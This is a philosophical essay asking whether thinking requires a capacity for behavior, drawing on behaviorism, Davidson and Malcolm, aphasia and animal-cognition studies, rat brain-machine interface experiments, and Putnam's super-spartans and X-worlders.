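# Does Thinking Require Any Capacity for Behavior?

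## What it would mean for thought to need behavior

Philosophers of mind disagree about whether a thing that thinks must be able to show that it does. This question arises in surgery, where anesthetists often paralyze patients as well as putting them to sleep. Occasionally a patient wakes while still paralyzed. In *Behaviourism*, Stout quotes one who reported being fully alert while surgeons removed an eye, and who "could do nothing to communicate my awareness". Stout, who defends the view that states of mind are dispositions to behave, cautions that a vivid nightmare might have left the same memory. But if the patient remembered correctly, then someone was awake, in distress and quite possibly thinking hard about how to attract attention, and nobody in the room could have seen a sign of it.

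That patient left the operating room and told people. In other cases, some real and some imaginary, the person never recovers, permanently loses the use of every muscle, or, at the extreme, has no body. These cases raise the question of whether thought requires some capacity for behavior, even one that never gets used, or whether something could think and yet be unable to show it in any circumstances.

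"Behavior" here means overt bodily movement, speech or, for a machine, output. Events inside the system, such as mental arithmetic or the changes in blood flow that a brain scanner detects, do not count. A behavioral capacity is an ability or disposition to produce behavior in some circumstances, even if those circumstances never arise. The surgical patient produced no behavior during the operation, but it is natural to say that the patient still had the capacity and the drug only blocked it.

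### Thinking, believing and being conscious

The word "thought" covers at least two things. Occurrent thought happens at a time, as when someone works out a sum, pictures a room or realizes that it is lunchtime. A standing attitude is a belief or desire that a person has even while asleep or attending to something else. Alston (1971), in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's grammatical test for the difference. A person can do long division for two minutes, stop, and start again after a break, but nobody can know something in that way.

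The difference matters because dispositions fit standing attitudes much better than they fit occurrent thoughts. Believing that apples are green looks like a disposition to say, expect and reach for certain things, whereas doing a sum looks like an event. Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, argues that to have a belief, a desire or a character trait just is to have certain dispositions. But even he denies that a sudden realization is itself a disposition, though he allows that it may be the way a disposition shows itself. Alston warns that even if "believes" is a purely dispositional word, the state it picks out may still involve something going on inside, so facts about the word do not settle what the state is made of.

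Consciousness is a further matter. A person can be in pain without thinking about anything, and it is at least arguable that some thinking goes on unconsciously. The best-known cases therefore bear on different questions:

- The super-spartans, imaginary people who suppress every sign of pain, are a case about sensation. It takes an extra step to draw a conclusion about thought from them.
- Dreams are conscious experiences first, and it is a further question how much thinking goes on in them.
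- Animals that solve problems without language, and locked-in patients who follow instructions in their heads, bear on occurrent thought directly.
- The Weather Watchers, creatures that the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined as incapable of any behavior, have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, so they raise every question at once.
- With isolated brain tissue the doubt is whether there is any experience there at all.
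- With a machine, one can ask whether it thinks and leave its consciousness open.

### Five claims about what thought requires

"Thought requires behavior" can mean several things, which differ a good deal in strength.

1. The speech claim: only a creature with language thinks.
2. The actual-behavior claim: only a creature that in fact behaves thinks.
3. The capacity claim: a thinker may never do anything, but it must have a disposition to behave in some circumstances.
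4. The kind claim: an individual may lack even the disposition, provided it belongs to a kind whose members normally behave.
5. The no-behavior claim: thought requires nothing behavioral, either in the thinker or in others of its kind.

A wordless animal that reasons would refute the speech claim but not the others. A human being who thinks but has lost every disposition to behave would refute the capacity claim. That case would not refute the kind claim, because human beings normally move and talk. Refuting the kind claim requires a thinker of a kind that never behaves. Nobody has found one, so philosophers have had to use imagined examples.

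The actual-behavior claim also depends on when the behavior has to happen. If it must accompany the thought, anyone who does mental arithmetic while sitting still disproves the claim. If it can happen at any point in the thinker's life, the claim is much harder to refute, because reporting a silent thought is itself behavior.

The first four claims are about what is necessary for thought, not what is sufficient. Many famous objections to behaviorism concern only sufficiency. Owens, for example, cites the philosopher Ned Block's "perfect pain-pretender", who is disposed to do everything a person in pain would do but feels nothing. Someone could accept that case and still hold that real pain, or real thought, requires a capacity for behavior, just as fire requires fuel even though fuel alone is not a fire. For machines too, whether passing a test proves that a machine thinks is a question about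 sufficiency, and whether failing one proves that it doesn't is a question about necessity.

Thought might still require some capacity for behavior even if it requires no particular behavior. Owens retells a stock example that goes back to the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, in which a man believes that it is raining but takes no umbrella because he enjoys getting wet. Believing that it is raining therefore does not require taking an umbrella. But the man will still tell you about the weather if you ask him, and he goes out to stand in the rain. His case gives no reason to think that a believer could lack every disposition to behave.

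"Requires" is ambiguous too. Human beings require oxygen because of the way their bodies work, but the idea of a person who manages without it isn't contradictory. A bachelor has to be unmarried because that is what the word means. Perhaps every thinker in our world can behave because brains evolved to steer bodies. Thought would then depend on behavior as people depend on oxygen, and a thinker with no behavioral capacity could still be perfectly intelligible. The philosophical dispute is mostly about the conceptual claim that such a thinker makes no sense. An imaginary creature can refute that claim if its description is coherent, but it can't show that thinkers in our world don't depend on behavior. A real patient who could think but had no capacity for behavior would refute both claims. The argument from an imaginary creature depends mostly on whether the description is in fact coherent.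 Stout complains that whoever assumes the possibility of a zombie, a being that behaves exactly as we do with no conscious mind, has already assumed that behaviorism is false. The same complaint could apply to any creature that a philosopher simply stipulates to be thinking.

Whether thought needs behavior is a separate question from whether we need behavioral evidence to attribute thought. Someone can require behavioral evidence before attributing a belief to anyone and still hold that there are beliefs we could never have evidence of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* treats this requirement as a mild attitude that few people would dispute. It adds that the step from saying that behavior warrants talk of belief to saying that believing consists in behavior is short and appealing.

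### Logical behaviorism

Logical behaviorists held that to be in a mental state is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways. Two other views are also called behaviorism. Methodological behaviorism is the rule that psychologists should study behavior and not mental states, and psychological behaviorism is a program for explaining behavior by stimuli, responses and histories of reward. Chomsky (1959) was criticizing psychological behaviorism when he argued that laboratory findings about reinforcement apply only superficially to complex human behavior. A reader could accept his whole argument and still find a mind without any capacity for behavior unintelligible.

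The doctrine grew out of logical positivism, whose proponents held that the meaning of a scientific statement lies in the observations that would verify it. Carl Hempel concluded that every meaningful psychological statement translates into one that uses only physical concepts. As Owens explains, Rudolf Carnap thought that calling a man excited was much like calling a wooden beam firm. The beam has a structure that makes it bear loads without breaking, and the man's body has a structure that makes him react to certain stimuli with agitated movements. On this approach, "Bob wants an apple" means that Bob will take an apple if someone offers him one, will say yes if someone asks, and so on. Putnam (1968), a critic of the view, wrote in *Brains and Behavior* that it implies all talk of mental events translates into talk about "actual or potential overt behaviour". He also pointed out that nobody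 had ever completed the translation.

Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, offers a first approximation for belief:

*S believes that p if and only if S, on being asked whether p is true, would assert it.*

The words "if and only if" combine two claims: anyone who would assert *p* believes it, which makes the disposition sufficient for belief, and anyone who believes *p* would assert it, which makes the disposition necessary. A fuller version would list much more than assertion, but it would still imply that there is no belief where no circumstances would bring out any of the listed behavior. Since the formula is supposed to give the meaning of "believes", this must hold in every case anyone can coherently describe. Logical behaviorism therefore implies the capacity claim, but not the actual-behavior claim, because the formula says "would". A woman whom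 nobody ever asks about *p* can believe it all her life. Schlosser notes that a behaviorist may prefer to write "is disposed to assert", since a disposition can remain while something blocks it, or can be of a kind that would vanish just when its trigger arrived.

The most damaging objection to the doctrine was that it is circular. A man who wants to keep his opinions to himself will not assert *p* when asked, so the formula needs an exception for what he wants, and "wants" is another mental word that must be translated. Owens uses the example of an umbrella to show that continuing the translation makes the definition uninformative, because believing that it is raining becomes a disposition to use an umbrella unless one is disposed not to.

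Schlosser thinks behaviorists can answer the circularity objection by borrowing a form of definition from functionalism, the view that defines mental states by their causal roles. On this definition, S is in pain if and only if there are inner states *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ such that bodily damage tends to cause *x*₁, *x*₁ tends to cause wincing and moaning and also tends to cause *x*₂ and *x*₃, and S is in *x*₁. We would ordinarily call *x*₂ and *x*₃ the desire to relieve the pain and a belief about how to do it, but no mental word appears after "if and only if". Schlosser still rejects behaviorism, partly because he thinks it cannot explain inner speech and mental imagery. The circularity objection shows that translating mental terms into behavioral ones is hard, but it gives no example of a thinker without behavioral capacity. The repaired definition, which functionalists accept, still mentions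 wincing and moaning, so the link between mind and behavior remained after logical behaviorism went out of fashion.

Ryle fits behaviorism awkwardly, though textbooks usually treat his book *The Concept of Mind* (1949) as its main statement. Much of the book does sound behaviorist. Ryle wrote that glass may be brittle without ever shattering, and that to speak of a person's mind is likewise to speak of abilities and inclinations. But on his account, someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin not only says so readily, skates warily and warns other skaters, but is also prone "to dwell in imagination on possible disasters". Owens uses this passage, along with Ryle's remark that much ordinary thinking is "silent soliloquy", to argue that Ryle was not a behaviorist. Alston finds him less consistent. On Alston's reading, Ryle's account of moods and of paying attention loses its point unless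 it excludes private events, though it is not clear that Ryle was prepared to exclude them.

Whichever interpretation of Ryle is correct, his list of dispositions leaves a gap in the argument that thought requires behavior. A person who can neither skate nor speak can still dwell on drowning. If the inner dispositions on the list can stand in for the outer ones, a belief can consist entirely of dispositions that are not dispositions to behave.

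### How much counts as behavior

A defender of the necessity claim might reply that dwelling on disasters is something a person does, and is therefore behavior. Many scientists would agree. In *Behavioural biologists do not agree on what constitutes behaviour*, Levitis, Lidicker and Freund (2009) collected more than 25 distinct definitions of the word and surveyed 174 members of three scientific societies. One item described a person who decides not to do anything tomorrow if it rains. Approval of this as an example of behavior was 81 percent, counting each "unsure" as half. Of the 24 respondents who held that behavior always works through the muscles, 17 still accepted the decision as behavior. Levitis and colleagues rejected the majority view, arguing that behavior relies on information processing but that the processing alone is not a response of the whole organism. They added that anyone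 who counts it as behavior would have no good reason to exclude hormonal feedback.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner deliberately widened the word "behavior" to include thought. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior* (2026), a series of extracts from his book on language, includes the line "Thought is simply behavior—verbal or nonverbal, covert or overt". Covert behavior is behavior that other people cannot observe, such as talking silently to oneself. Skinner admitted that it was tempting to leave it out, but he wrote in another extract from the Foundation that the account would then have "embarrassing gaps". He saw no difference in principle between covert and overt behavior, and *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* quotes his remark that "The skin is not that important as a boundary."

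This was a substantive proposal for Skinner's purposes, since it implied that the same principles of reinforcement govern silent thought and speech. But if a thought is itself a piece of behavior, every thinker behaves simply by thinking. The surgical patient was behaving on the table, and a creature with no means of affecting anything outside itself would be too. No case could then count against the claim that thought requires behavior, because the claim requires only that something happen inside the thinker and leaves open whether the thinker must be able to express thoughts outwardly.

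Behaviorists have noticed the difficulty. *On the "Strength" of Behavior* warns that admitting private behavior threatens the assumption that behavior is open to observation, and illustrates the point with an imaginary machine that prints out a person's thoughts from physiological measurements. If the person denies having had a printed thought, it is unclear what would show whether the person or the machine is wrong. Howard Rachlin, in *Is talking to yourself thinking?*, describes two ways for a behaviorist to limit what counts as behavior. One is to hold that private behavior consists of tiny movements of the speech muscles. This gives the claim content again and makes it testable, since thinking of that sort ought to stop when the muscles do. (Skinner saw nothing to gain from equating thinking with subaudible talking, according to a further extract from the B. F. Skinner Foundation.) The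 other is to reserve mental words for long patterns of overt behavior, in which case talking silently to oneself is not thinking. Most people will find that hard to believe of someone who has just done a sum in their head.

Limiting "behavior" to movement, speech and output keeps the claim that thought needs behavior from being true by definition, so all four necessity claims could be refuted. The claim that thought needs speech is the most vulnerable, because one animal that reasons without words would disprove it.

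## Thinkers without language

Descartes was confident that no animal thinks without language. He pointed out that even dull-witted people put words or signs together to make their thoughts known, and that no animal does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* calls this his language-test argument. By "thought" he apparently meant occurrent thought. But an animal that had such thoughts and no means of expressing them would also fail his test. Ruling out such an animal requires showing that thought without language is impossible. The American philosopher Donald Davidson tried to do this in two essays, *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982).

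### Davidson's argument

Davidson did not claim that people think in words, or that every thought has a sentence to match it. He claimed that a creature can have thoughts only if it can interpret the speech of others. By "thoughts" he meant beliefs, desires, intentions and other states whose content we give with a "that" clause, as in "she believes that it is raining". The argument goes like this:

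1. Having any thought requires having beliefs, and each belief requires many others.
2. Having a belief requires having the concept of belief.
3. Having the concept of belief requires having a language.
4. So a creature without language has no beliefs, and therefore no thoughts.

Davidson supported the claim that beliefs come in networks with the example of a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak. We say the dog believes the cat went up that oak. Does the dog also believe the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or the same tree as last time, if the oak is both? Davidson thought nobody can have a belief about a tree without many general beliefs about trees, and he saw nothing in the dog's behavior to show that it has them.

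One can accept that beliefs come in networks and still credit the dog with its own network of beliefs about cats, climbing and what happens when it barks. If no English sentence captures exactly what the dog believes, that may only mean that English is poorly suited to describing dogs' beliefs. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Stephen Stich describes beliefs and desires as states that we identify by what they do. A dog's desire for food combines with its belief about where a bone is to produce a desire to go and get the bone. Language plays no part in that description. Still, Stich took seriously the difficulty of saying what a dog believes, and he did not think the question in his title had a simple answer.

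The claim that belief requires the concept of belief is much more surprising. Davidson's reason was that a believer must understand that it could be mistaken. Suppose you believe that you have a coin in your pocket, and you turn the pocket out and find nothing. On Davidson's account, to be surprised you must not only change your mind about the coin but also notice that your earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. The blog Notes from the Wired quotes him as writing in *Rational Animals* that "in order to think, one must have the concept of a thought".

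But a dog that digs for a bone and finds none can stop, sniff and dig somewhere else. To do this it has to register that the bone isn't there, but not obviously anything about its own earlier state of mind. The philosopher Adina Roskies allows that sophisticated reasoning may require a creature to think of itself as a believer, but she finds no clear argument that simply having beliefs requires this. Small children are another difficulty for Davidson. Many three-year-olds talk fluently but fail the standard false-belief test, in which a child has to predict where someone will look for a toy that was moved while that person was out of the room. If they fail because they lack the concept of belief, Davidson has to say that a child who tells you the toy is in the box doesn't believe it is.

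Davidson connected the concept of belief to language through the idea of objective truth. To understand that a belief can be false is to distinguish how things are from how someone takes them to be. He thought that creatures acquire this distinction by talking to each other about a shared world, because a speaker can then find that someone else's view of an object differs from their own. He admitted in *Rational Animals* that he could not prove that language was the only way to acquire it, but he had no idea what another way would be.

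Some evidence suggests that the concept of belief can survive the loss of grammar. Brain damage left a patient known as PH unable to cope with the embedded clauses that English speakers use to report beliefs ("she thinks that..."). PH still performed almost perfectly on false-belief tasks, and also succeeded on a nonverbal task about what one person believes another believes. However, PH had once had language and may have needed it to acquire the concept.

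Roskies argues that Davidson's premises are all true only if "concept of belief" means different things in different premises, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. If having the concept just means being sensitive to things turning out differently than expected, then perhaps every believer has it, but a dog could have it without language. If having it means understanding that people have states of mind that can be true or false, acquiring it may well take language, but there is little reason to think every believer has acquired it.

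### Thinking something and having the thought

The dog and the cat come from Norman Malcolm, who used them in *Thoughtless Brutes* (1972) to defend a more moderate view. Malcolm observed that we readily say the dog thinks the cat is up the tree, but we would not say that the dog has the thought that the cat is up the tree, or that the thought has just occurred to it. People also think many things without having the corresponding thought. A driver who brakes at a red light thinks that the light is red, but the words "that light is red" rarely go through the driver's mind. Malcolm objected that Descartes treated all of mental life as a matter of having thoughts, and so concluded that animals, which have no thoughts, have no minds. Malcolm agreed that animals have no thoughts, and considered it senseless even to suppose that they might, because he believed that having thoughts was too closely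 tied to being able to put them into words.

The distinction is a good one, but Malcolm's argument for denying thoughts to animals depends heavily on what it sounds natural to say. We may be reluctant to say that an idea struck the dog simply because dogs can't tell us about their ideas. If so, our reluctance reflects the limits of our evidence, and the dog might have ideas anyway.

Malcolm's view makes it harder to find a counterexample. When a dog thinks that the cat is up the tree, this could be just a standing attitude, which the dog shows by barking and waiting. Much sensible animal behavior is therefore compatible with his view. A counterexample would have to be a creature without language that thinks something through at a particular time, as people do when they work out a sum.

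### Reasoning after language is gone

Some people can still work out sums after losing most of their language. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men in their fifties with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The men could still match many single words to pictures, but none could build a clause. In one test, they heard sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between two pictures, one of which showed the lion killing the man. Guessing would get about 50 out of 100, and the three men got 49, 32 and 38.

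Some arithmetic problems have the same feature. For example, 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers in different roles. The three men got 40, 35 and 37 out of 40 such subtractions right, and 37, 34 and 38 out of 40 divisions. They also solved most of a set of 64 problems with brackets, where working from left to right gives the wrong answer. In another task, one of the men, S.O., a former university professor, had to keep writing larger numbers without reaching 3. He wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, then switched to raising the last digit, and later went back to adding decimal places, which is hard to describe except as thinking about the problem.

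The men probably weren't doing the sums silently in number words. S.A., who scored 19 out of 20 in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, matched spoken number words to written ones correctly only 43 percent of the time, even for numbers up to 20. But all three men handled numerals very well, and someone who thinks thought requires language could reply that numerals are a kind of language. Tasks without numerals provide better evidence against that reply.

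*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports how S.A. and another of the men, P.R., did on such a task. They looked at drawings of one character doing something to another and judged whether the event was plausible. They did nearly as well as healthy people their age, although they were very poor at matching sentences to pictures. In healthy people, the brain's language areas were active during the same task, so people may use these areas for the task without needing them.

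In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review the evidence and conclude that language is not necessary for any form of thought that researchers have tested. They cite people with severe aphasia who can reason about causes, find their way around and understand what someone else believes. They also cite brain scans in which the language areas are largely inactive while healthy people do mathematics or logic, or read computer code.

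In the newest study, *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested abstract reasoning in S.A., now aged 78, and in a 50-year-old patient, G.S. In one task, the patients saw one list of numbers turn into another, for example 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. They had to find the rule and try it on new lists. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither score differed significantly from those of healthy people. G.S. drew diagrams of the rules. The two also completed patterns of geometric shapes, a task with no words or numerals, and scored 25 and 26 out of 30. Both scores are about two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

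Other evidence links language loss to poorer reasoning. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) compared 37 stroke patients who had aphasia with 23 who did not. The patients had to put pictures in an order that told a story. Those with aphasia averaged 34.8 percent and those without averaged 60.8 percent. The difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, time since the stroke and lesion size. The two groups did about equally well on a task that only involved matching faces. Baldo and colleagues also argue that patients whom other researchers describe as severely aphasic often keep some core language, and Varley's three men did understand many single words.

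Kean and colleagues reply that the language areas lie close to areas that people use for other kinds of thinking, so a large stroke will often damage both. This is plausible for Baldo's patients. The lesions in the aphasic group were on average more than four times as large as those in the other group, and a statistical adjustment for size doesn't account for where the damage is. Also, only 13.5 percent of the aphasic patients were significantly impaired at arranging the pictures by the norms for their age. The averages are a reason to think, as Baldo and colleagues do, that language helps people reason. But S.A. and G.S. apparently reason without it, so the averages are only weak evidence that reasoning requires language.

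Another kind of evidence for the importance of language comes from experiments in which people do a nonverbal task while saying words or syllables. Sometimes the talking makes them worse at the task. Kean and colleagues object that many of these experiments don't compare the talking with an equally hard nonverbal distraction. Repeating syllables also occupies the brain areas that control speech more than those that process words and grammar.

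The aphasia studies have a more serious limitation, which The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out when it reported on Varley's patients. The patients had language when they learned arithmetic, and perhaps nobody could learn arithmetic without it. Fedorenko and colleagues respond that deaf children whose parents don't sign may go for years with almost no language, yet can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. But Baldo and colleagues describe a deaf woman known as Chelsea, who had no exposure to language until she was 32. She did well on several visual and spatial tests but poorly on tests of reasoning. Without language, she had also missed most of what other people could have taught her, so it is difficult to know how much of her poor reasoning was due to lacking words to think with.

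Jeffrey Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* (2024), rejects Fedorenko's view that language is mainly for communication. He argues that language creates thoughts and people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. Even if he is right, this would not show that all thought requires language. Creatures without language may still have some thoughts, even if others, perhaps including thoughts about next Tuesday or the square root of two, require it.

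### How a test can miss what an animal knows

The problem about learning does not arise for animals that have never had language. Fedorenko and colleagues list apes, crows, elephants and octopuses among the animals that solve problems and draw inferences. But how capable an animal seems depends heavily on how people test it, as the history of research on dogs shows.

Psychologists wanted to know whether dogs have object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. In the usual test, the experimenter puts a treat in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. If the dog looks behind the screen, it has apparently worked out where the treat must be. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, use this test as a warning to people who test AI systems.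 They write that dogs did badly and that early researchers concluded they lack object permanence, but that later work traced the failures to the container, which distracted the dogs.

Gagnon and Doré reported in 1992 that dogs could find a treat moved behind a screen inside a container, though they made more mistakes than when they saw the treat itself go behind the screen. Other researchers then suspected that the successful dogs were only following the container or taking hints from where the experimenter stood. So the same test could make a dog look either more or less clever than it was.

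Researchers made progress by simplifying the task. *What do dogs know about hidden objects?* describes an apparatus with a box at each end of a beam. The experimenter hides something in one box and turns the beam 90 degrees, which leaves no empty box at the original hiding place to distract the dog. Dogs search accurately in this setup. Zentall and Pattison, in *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (2016), conclude that dogs understand that a hidden object can move, and that they can remember where it went for a considerable time. They also found evidence of object permanence with a method that measures whether an animal reacts more strongly, usually by looking longer, to an event it should not expect. Davidson would presumably have denied that these dogs were surprised in his sense, since nothing in their reactions shows that they thought about their earlier beliefs.

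When dogs failed the original test because of the container, the result was a false negative, indicating that they lacked an ability they had. Descartes's test is even more likely to produce false negatives. An animal can pass it only by using language, so the test will miss every thinker without language, if any exist.

### Moving an object without moving

The thinkers described so far could all act on what they thought. S.O. wrote his numbers down, G.S. drew diagrams, and the dogs walked to the right box. These cases are good evidence that thought doesn't require language, but they leave open whether it requires some other kind of behavior. An experiment on rats offers slightly more evidence on that question, because the researchers detected what was probably a kind of thinking while the animals kept still.

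*Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface* (Lai, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with rats that used place cells, neurons that each fire when the animal is in particular places. These cells are in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The rats first ran on a spherical treadmill that moved them through a virtual arena, where they got a drink each time they reached a marked goal. Meanwhile, a computer learned to work out a rat's location from the activity of its place cells. The researchers then disconnected the treadmill, so that running no longer had any effect. Instead, the computer read the rat's brain activity ten times a second and moved something in the arena to the location that activity represented.

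In one version of the task, the rat moved through the virtual arena. In the other, it stayed at the center and moved an object, which it had to bring to the goal and keep there. Three of the four rats learned both versions, and the fourth learned neither. To check that the rats weren't reaching the goals by luck, the researchers calculated how long the same paths would have taken to reach randomly chosen goals. The paths would have taken much longer.

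At first the rats ran anyway, but they ran less as they went on. In 10 of the 161 trials in which they had to move themselves to the goal, they stayed still throughout and reached it every time. When they were moving the object, the treadmill hardly moved during 38 periods of at least eight seconds. In 34 of these, the rat was bringing the object to the goal or holding it there, and the longest lasted 44 seconds. The rats could still turn their bodies and usually faced the goal. But turning wasn't enough to succeed, because the pattern of activity they had to produce depended on the goal's location in the arena, not only on its direction from the rat.

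Lai and colleagues compare what the rats did to imagination, noting that when people recall or imagine something, neurons in the hippocampus fire much as they did when the person first saw it. A more cautious interpretation is that the rats were attending to a goal they could see, and that this was enough to activate the pattern.

In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) removed the visible goal. Six rats explored a maze with two arms and then stayed near its center, where they couldn't see the ends of the arms. Whenever a rat's place cells produced the pattern for the end of the target arm, a tone sounded, and the rat could poke its nose into a port for a reward. The pattern appeared about twice as often as in sessions where the researchers rewarded the rats for turning their heads. Patterns for the near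 end of the same arm did not become more common. The activity usually jumped to the distant place without passing through the locations in between.

This makes it less likely that the rats were only attending to something in view, but it doesn't prove that they were picturing the place. Skinner thought that reinforcement works on covert behavior just as it does on overt behavior, so he could have said that the reward had simply made a covert response more frequent. Still, these experiments are probably the closest anyone has come to observing an animal have a thought, in the sense in which Malcolm said it was senseless to suppose that an animal could have one.

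The rat experiments also go beyond the example of silent mental arithmetic, which a person can report afterwards. A rat can't report what it was thinking, so the evidence came from its brain activity at the time. Moving the object might count as behavior if the interface gave the rats a kind of artificial limb. But Coulter's rats often produced the pattern for the distant place without triggering a reward, and then it had no effect outside the animal.

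The experiments don't show that a creature could think with no capacity for behavior. Lai's rats had learned the arena by running through it, and they could run, turn and drink the whole time.

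## People who suppress every sign of pain

A person may also keep still to hide pain. Most people learn to do this early. *A child in pain*, a review of research on how children express pain, notes that adults expect children to hide pain unless it is serious, though this varies between ethnic groups. Putnam imagined people who had learned to suppress every sign of pain. He wanted to show that the statement that someone is in pain implies nothing about how that person behaves.

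When Putnam first presented his paper, in 1961, he argued against the view that the meaning of "pain" guarantees at least some connection with behavior, for example that people in pain normally wince or complain. He thought many philosophers held this view but that none still held the stronger one, that talk about the mind translates into talk about behavior.

Putnam compared "pain" to the name of a disease. Doctors could recognize polio by its symptoms before anyone knew what caused it. After researchers found the virus, doctors concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. Putnam's explanation was that "polio" had always meant the disease normally responsible for those symptoms, not the symptoms. In the same way, we identify pain as the feeling that normally makes people wince and cry out, but the word refers to the feeling, not the behavior. Perhaps people could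 never have learned to talk about pain as we do if nobody had ever winced, but it doesn't follow that there would have been no pain.

### From super-spartans to X-worlders

The super-spartans are a community whose adults have trained themselves for years to suppress all involuntary signs of pain. They don't flinch, sweat or grit their teeth. They feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, but they hide it for ideological reasons. If someone asks, they may say in a pleasant voice that they are in agony, and they admit that keeping calm takes a great effort of will.

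*Some objections to behaviorism* (Speaks, 2006) lists three connections that remain in this story: super-spartans still report their pain, their children show pain before they are trained, and the pain still has its usual causes. Putnam altered the story to remove all three.

Putnam dealt with the children by supposing that, after millions of years, super-spartan babies are born speaking the language, knowing the multiplication table and sharing their parents' views about pain, so nobody of any age ever winces. To show that denying their pain would be absurd, he imagined that we convert one adult to our way of thinking. The man begins to wince and groan, and tells us that his pains are no worse than before. A behaviorist could then accept that the whole species feels pain, because one member has shown it. But this implies that if that man had never lived, it would have been improper to say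 that any of them felt pain.

The usual causes of pain are easier to remove. Putnam imagined a species that feels pain only in a magnetic field, which does them no detectable harm, and supposed that they too adopt the spartan ideology. Their pain still has an external cause, so it is still connected to the world. But this connection doesn't help anyone who thinks that pain requires behavior, because being in a magnetic field isn't behavior.

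The inhabitants of what Putnam called the X-world have been super-spartans for so long that they suppress even talk of pain and pretend not to know what the word means. An X-worlder may think that he will scream if the pain goes on for another minute, and then that he mustn't because it would disgrace his family, but he says nothing and his face doesn't change.

The argument can be set out in four steps:

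1. If even the weaker form of logical behaviorism is true, "she is in pain" implies something about behavior, if only about how people in pain normally behave.
2. An implication that comes from the meaning of a word holds in every situation that anyone can coherently describe.
3. The X-world is a coherent description of people who are in pain and never show it.
4. So "she is in pain" implies nothing about behavior, and logical behaviorism is false.

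The argument depends mostly on the third step. Putnam concluded that logical behaviorism is a mistake if the story "is not, in some disguised way, self-contradictory".

### How anyone could find out

Putnam expected logical behaviorists to answer that the story makes no sense because nobody could test whether X-worlders feel pain if they behave exactly like people who have never felt it. Putnam thought that untestable statements could still be meaningful, but he chose to argue that this one is testable. The story implies only that we can't detect the pain by watching what X-worlders do, so we could still look for it by examining their brains.

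He first suggested looking for a pattern of electrical spikes that accompanies pain in human beings. He admitted that this was too simple, because we would know only that the spikes accompany pain in people who show it, and X-worlders might be different.

Putnam therefore imagined that scientists discover "V-waves" coming from human brains and find a fairly simple way to decode them into a person's unspoken thoughts. The same method, applied to X-worlders, produces coherent English about how much something hurts. A spike could have almost any cause, but it is very hard to explain why waves would decode into coherent sentences unless they carried the X-worlders' thoughts. He compared this to how astronomers know the sun contains cadmium. They recognize its lines in the spectrum of sunlight, though nobody has gone to the sun to check that cadmium produces the same lines there.

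A behaviorist might complain that Putnam has quietly changed the meaning of "pain" so that anyone with the right brain state counts as being in pain, whatever else we learn. Putnam answered by describing a discovery that would change his mind. Suppose X-worlders' brains also give off "W-waves", which human brains don't, and these decode into gloating that the V-waves have fooled the Earthlings and there was never any pain. We would then have good reason to doubt that V-waves mean the same thing in X-worlders as in us.

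Scientists can now do some of what Putnam imagined. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity from four people who had lost most or all of their ability to speak, using electrodes in a part of the brain that controls movement. A computer decoded sentences that the participants imagined saying. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, tested with two participants, its word error rates ranged from 26 to 54 percent. Two participants also counted colored shapes on a screen without being told to count in words, and the numbers the computer decoded tended to rise as they counted. When the researchers asked participants to think about something like a favorite movie quote, the output was mostly gibberish.

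These results complicate Putnam's argument from coherence. The decoder for imagined sentences used a language model, which favors likely sequences of words, so its output would be somewhat coherent even if the brain signals were poor. For the counting task, Kunz and colleagues used a version that predicted each number independently, so it had no built-in tendency to produce rising sequences. *Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) raises the same issue. It presents a method for describing videos that people are watching or remembering, which changes the words of a candidate description until its meaning matches the brain activity. Because the method is designed to produce readable text, the evidence that it works is that the text fits the video. Similarly, decoded complaints from an X-worlder would be convincing if they appeared when he touched a hot poker and stopped when he let go.

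Kunz and colleagues also found that a decoder trained only on attempts to speak aloud could decode imagined speech better than chance. This suggests a way to test X-worlders even if they won't cooperate on the subject of pain. They talk freely about everything else, so one could train a decoder on that speech and then apply it to their silent thoughts.

Putnam's waves are a good answer to the charge that the story is untestable. They don't rule out a hidden contradiction in it, and they give no information about what X-worlders are disposed to do. A behaviorist could reply that giving off V-waves is behavior, but this would widen the word "behavior" as Skinner did.

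### What X-worlders would do if they stopped caring

Stout replies that behaviorism requires only that people in pain be disposed to behave in certain ways, not that they actually do so. Super-spartans meet this requirement, he argues, because they would express their pain if they no longer had a reason to hide it.

Several details of Putnam's story support Stout. Keeping calm takes super-spartans great effort, which it wouldn't if they had no tendency to cry out. The X-worlder is afraid that he will scream. The convert starts to wince as soon as he gives up the ideology, which is good evidence that he was disposed to wince all along.

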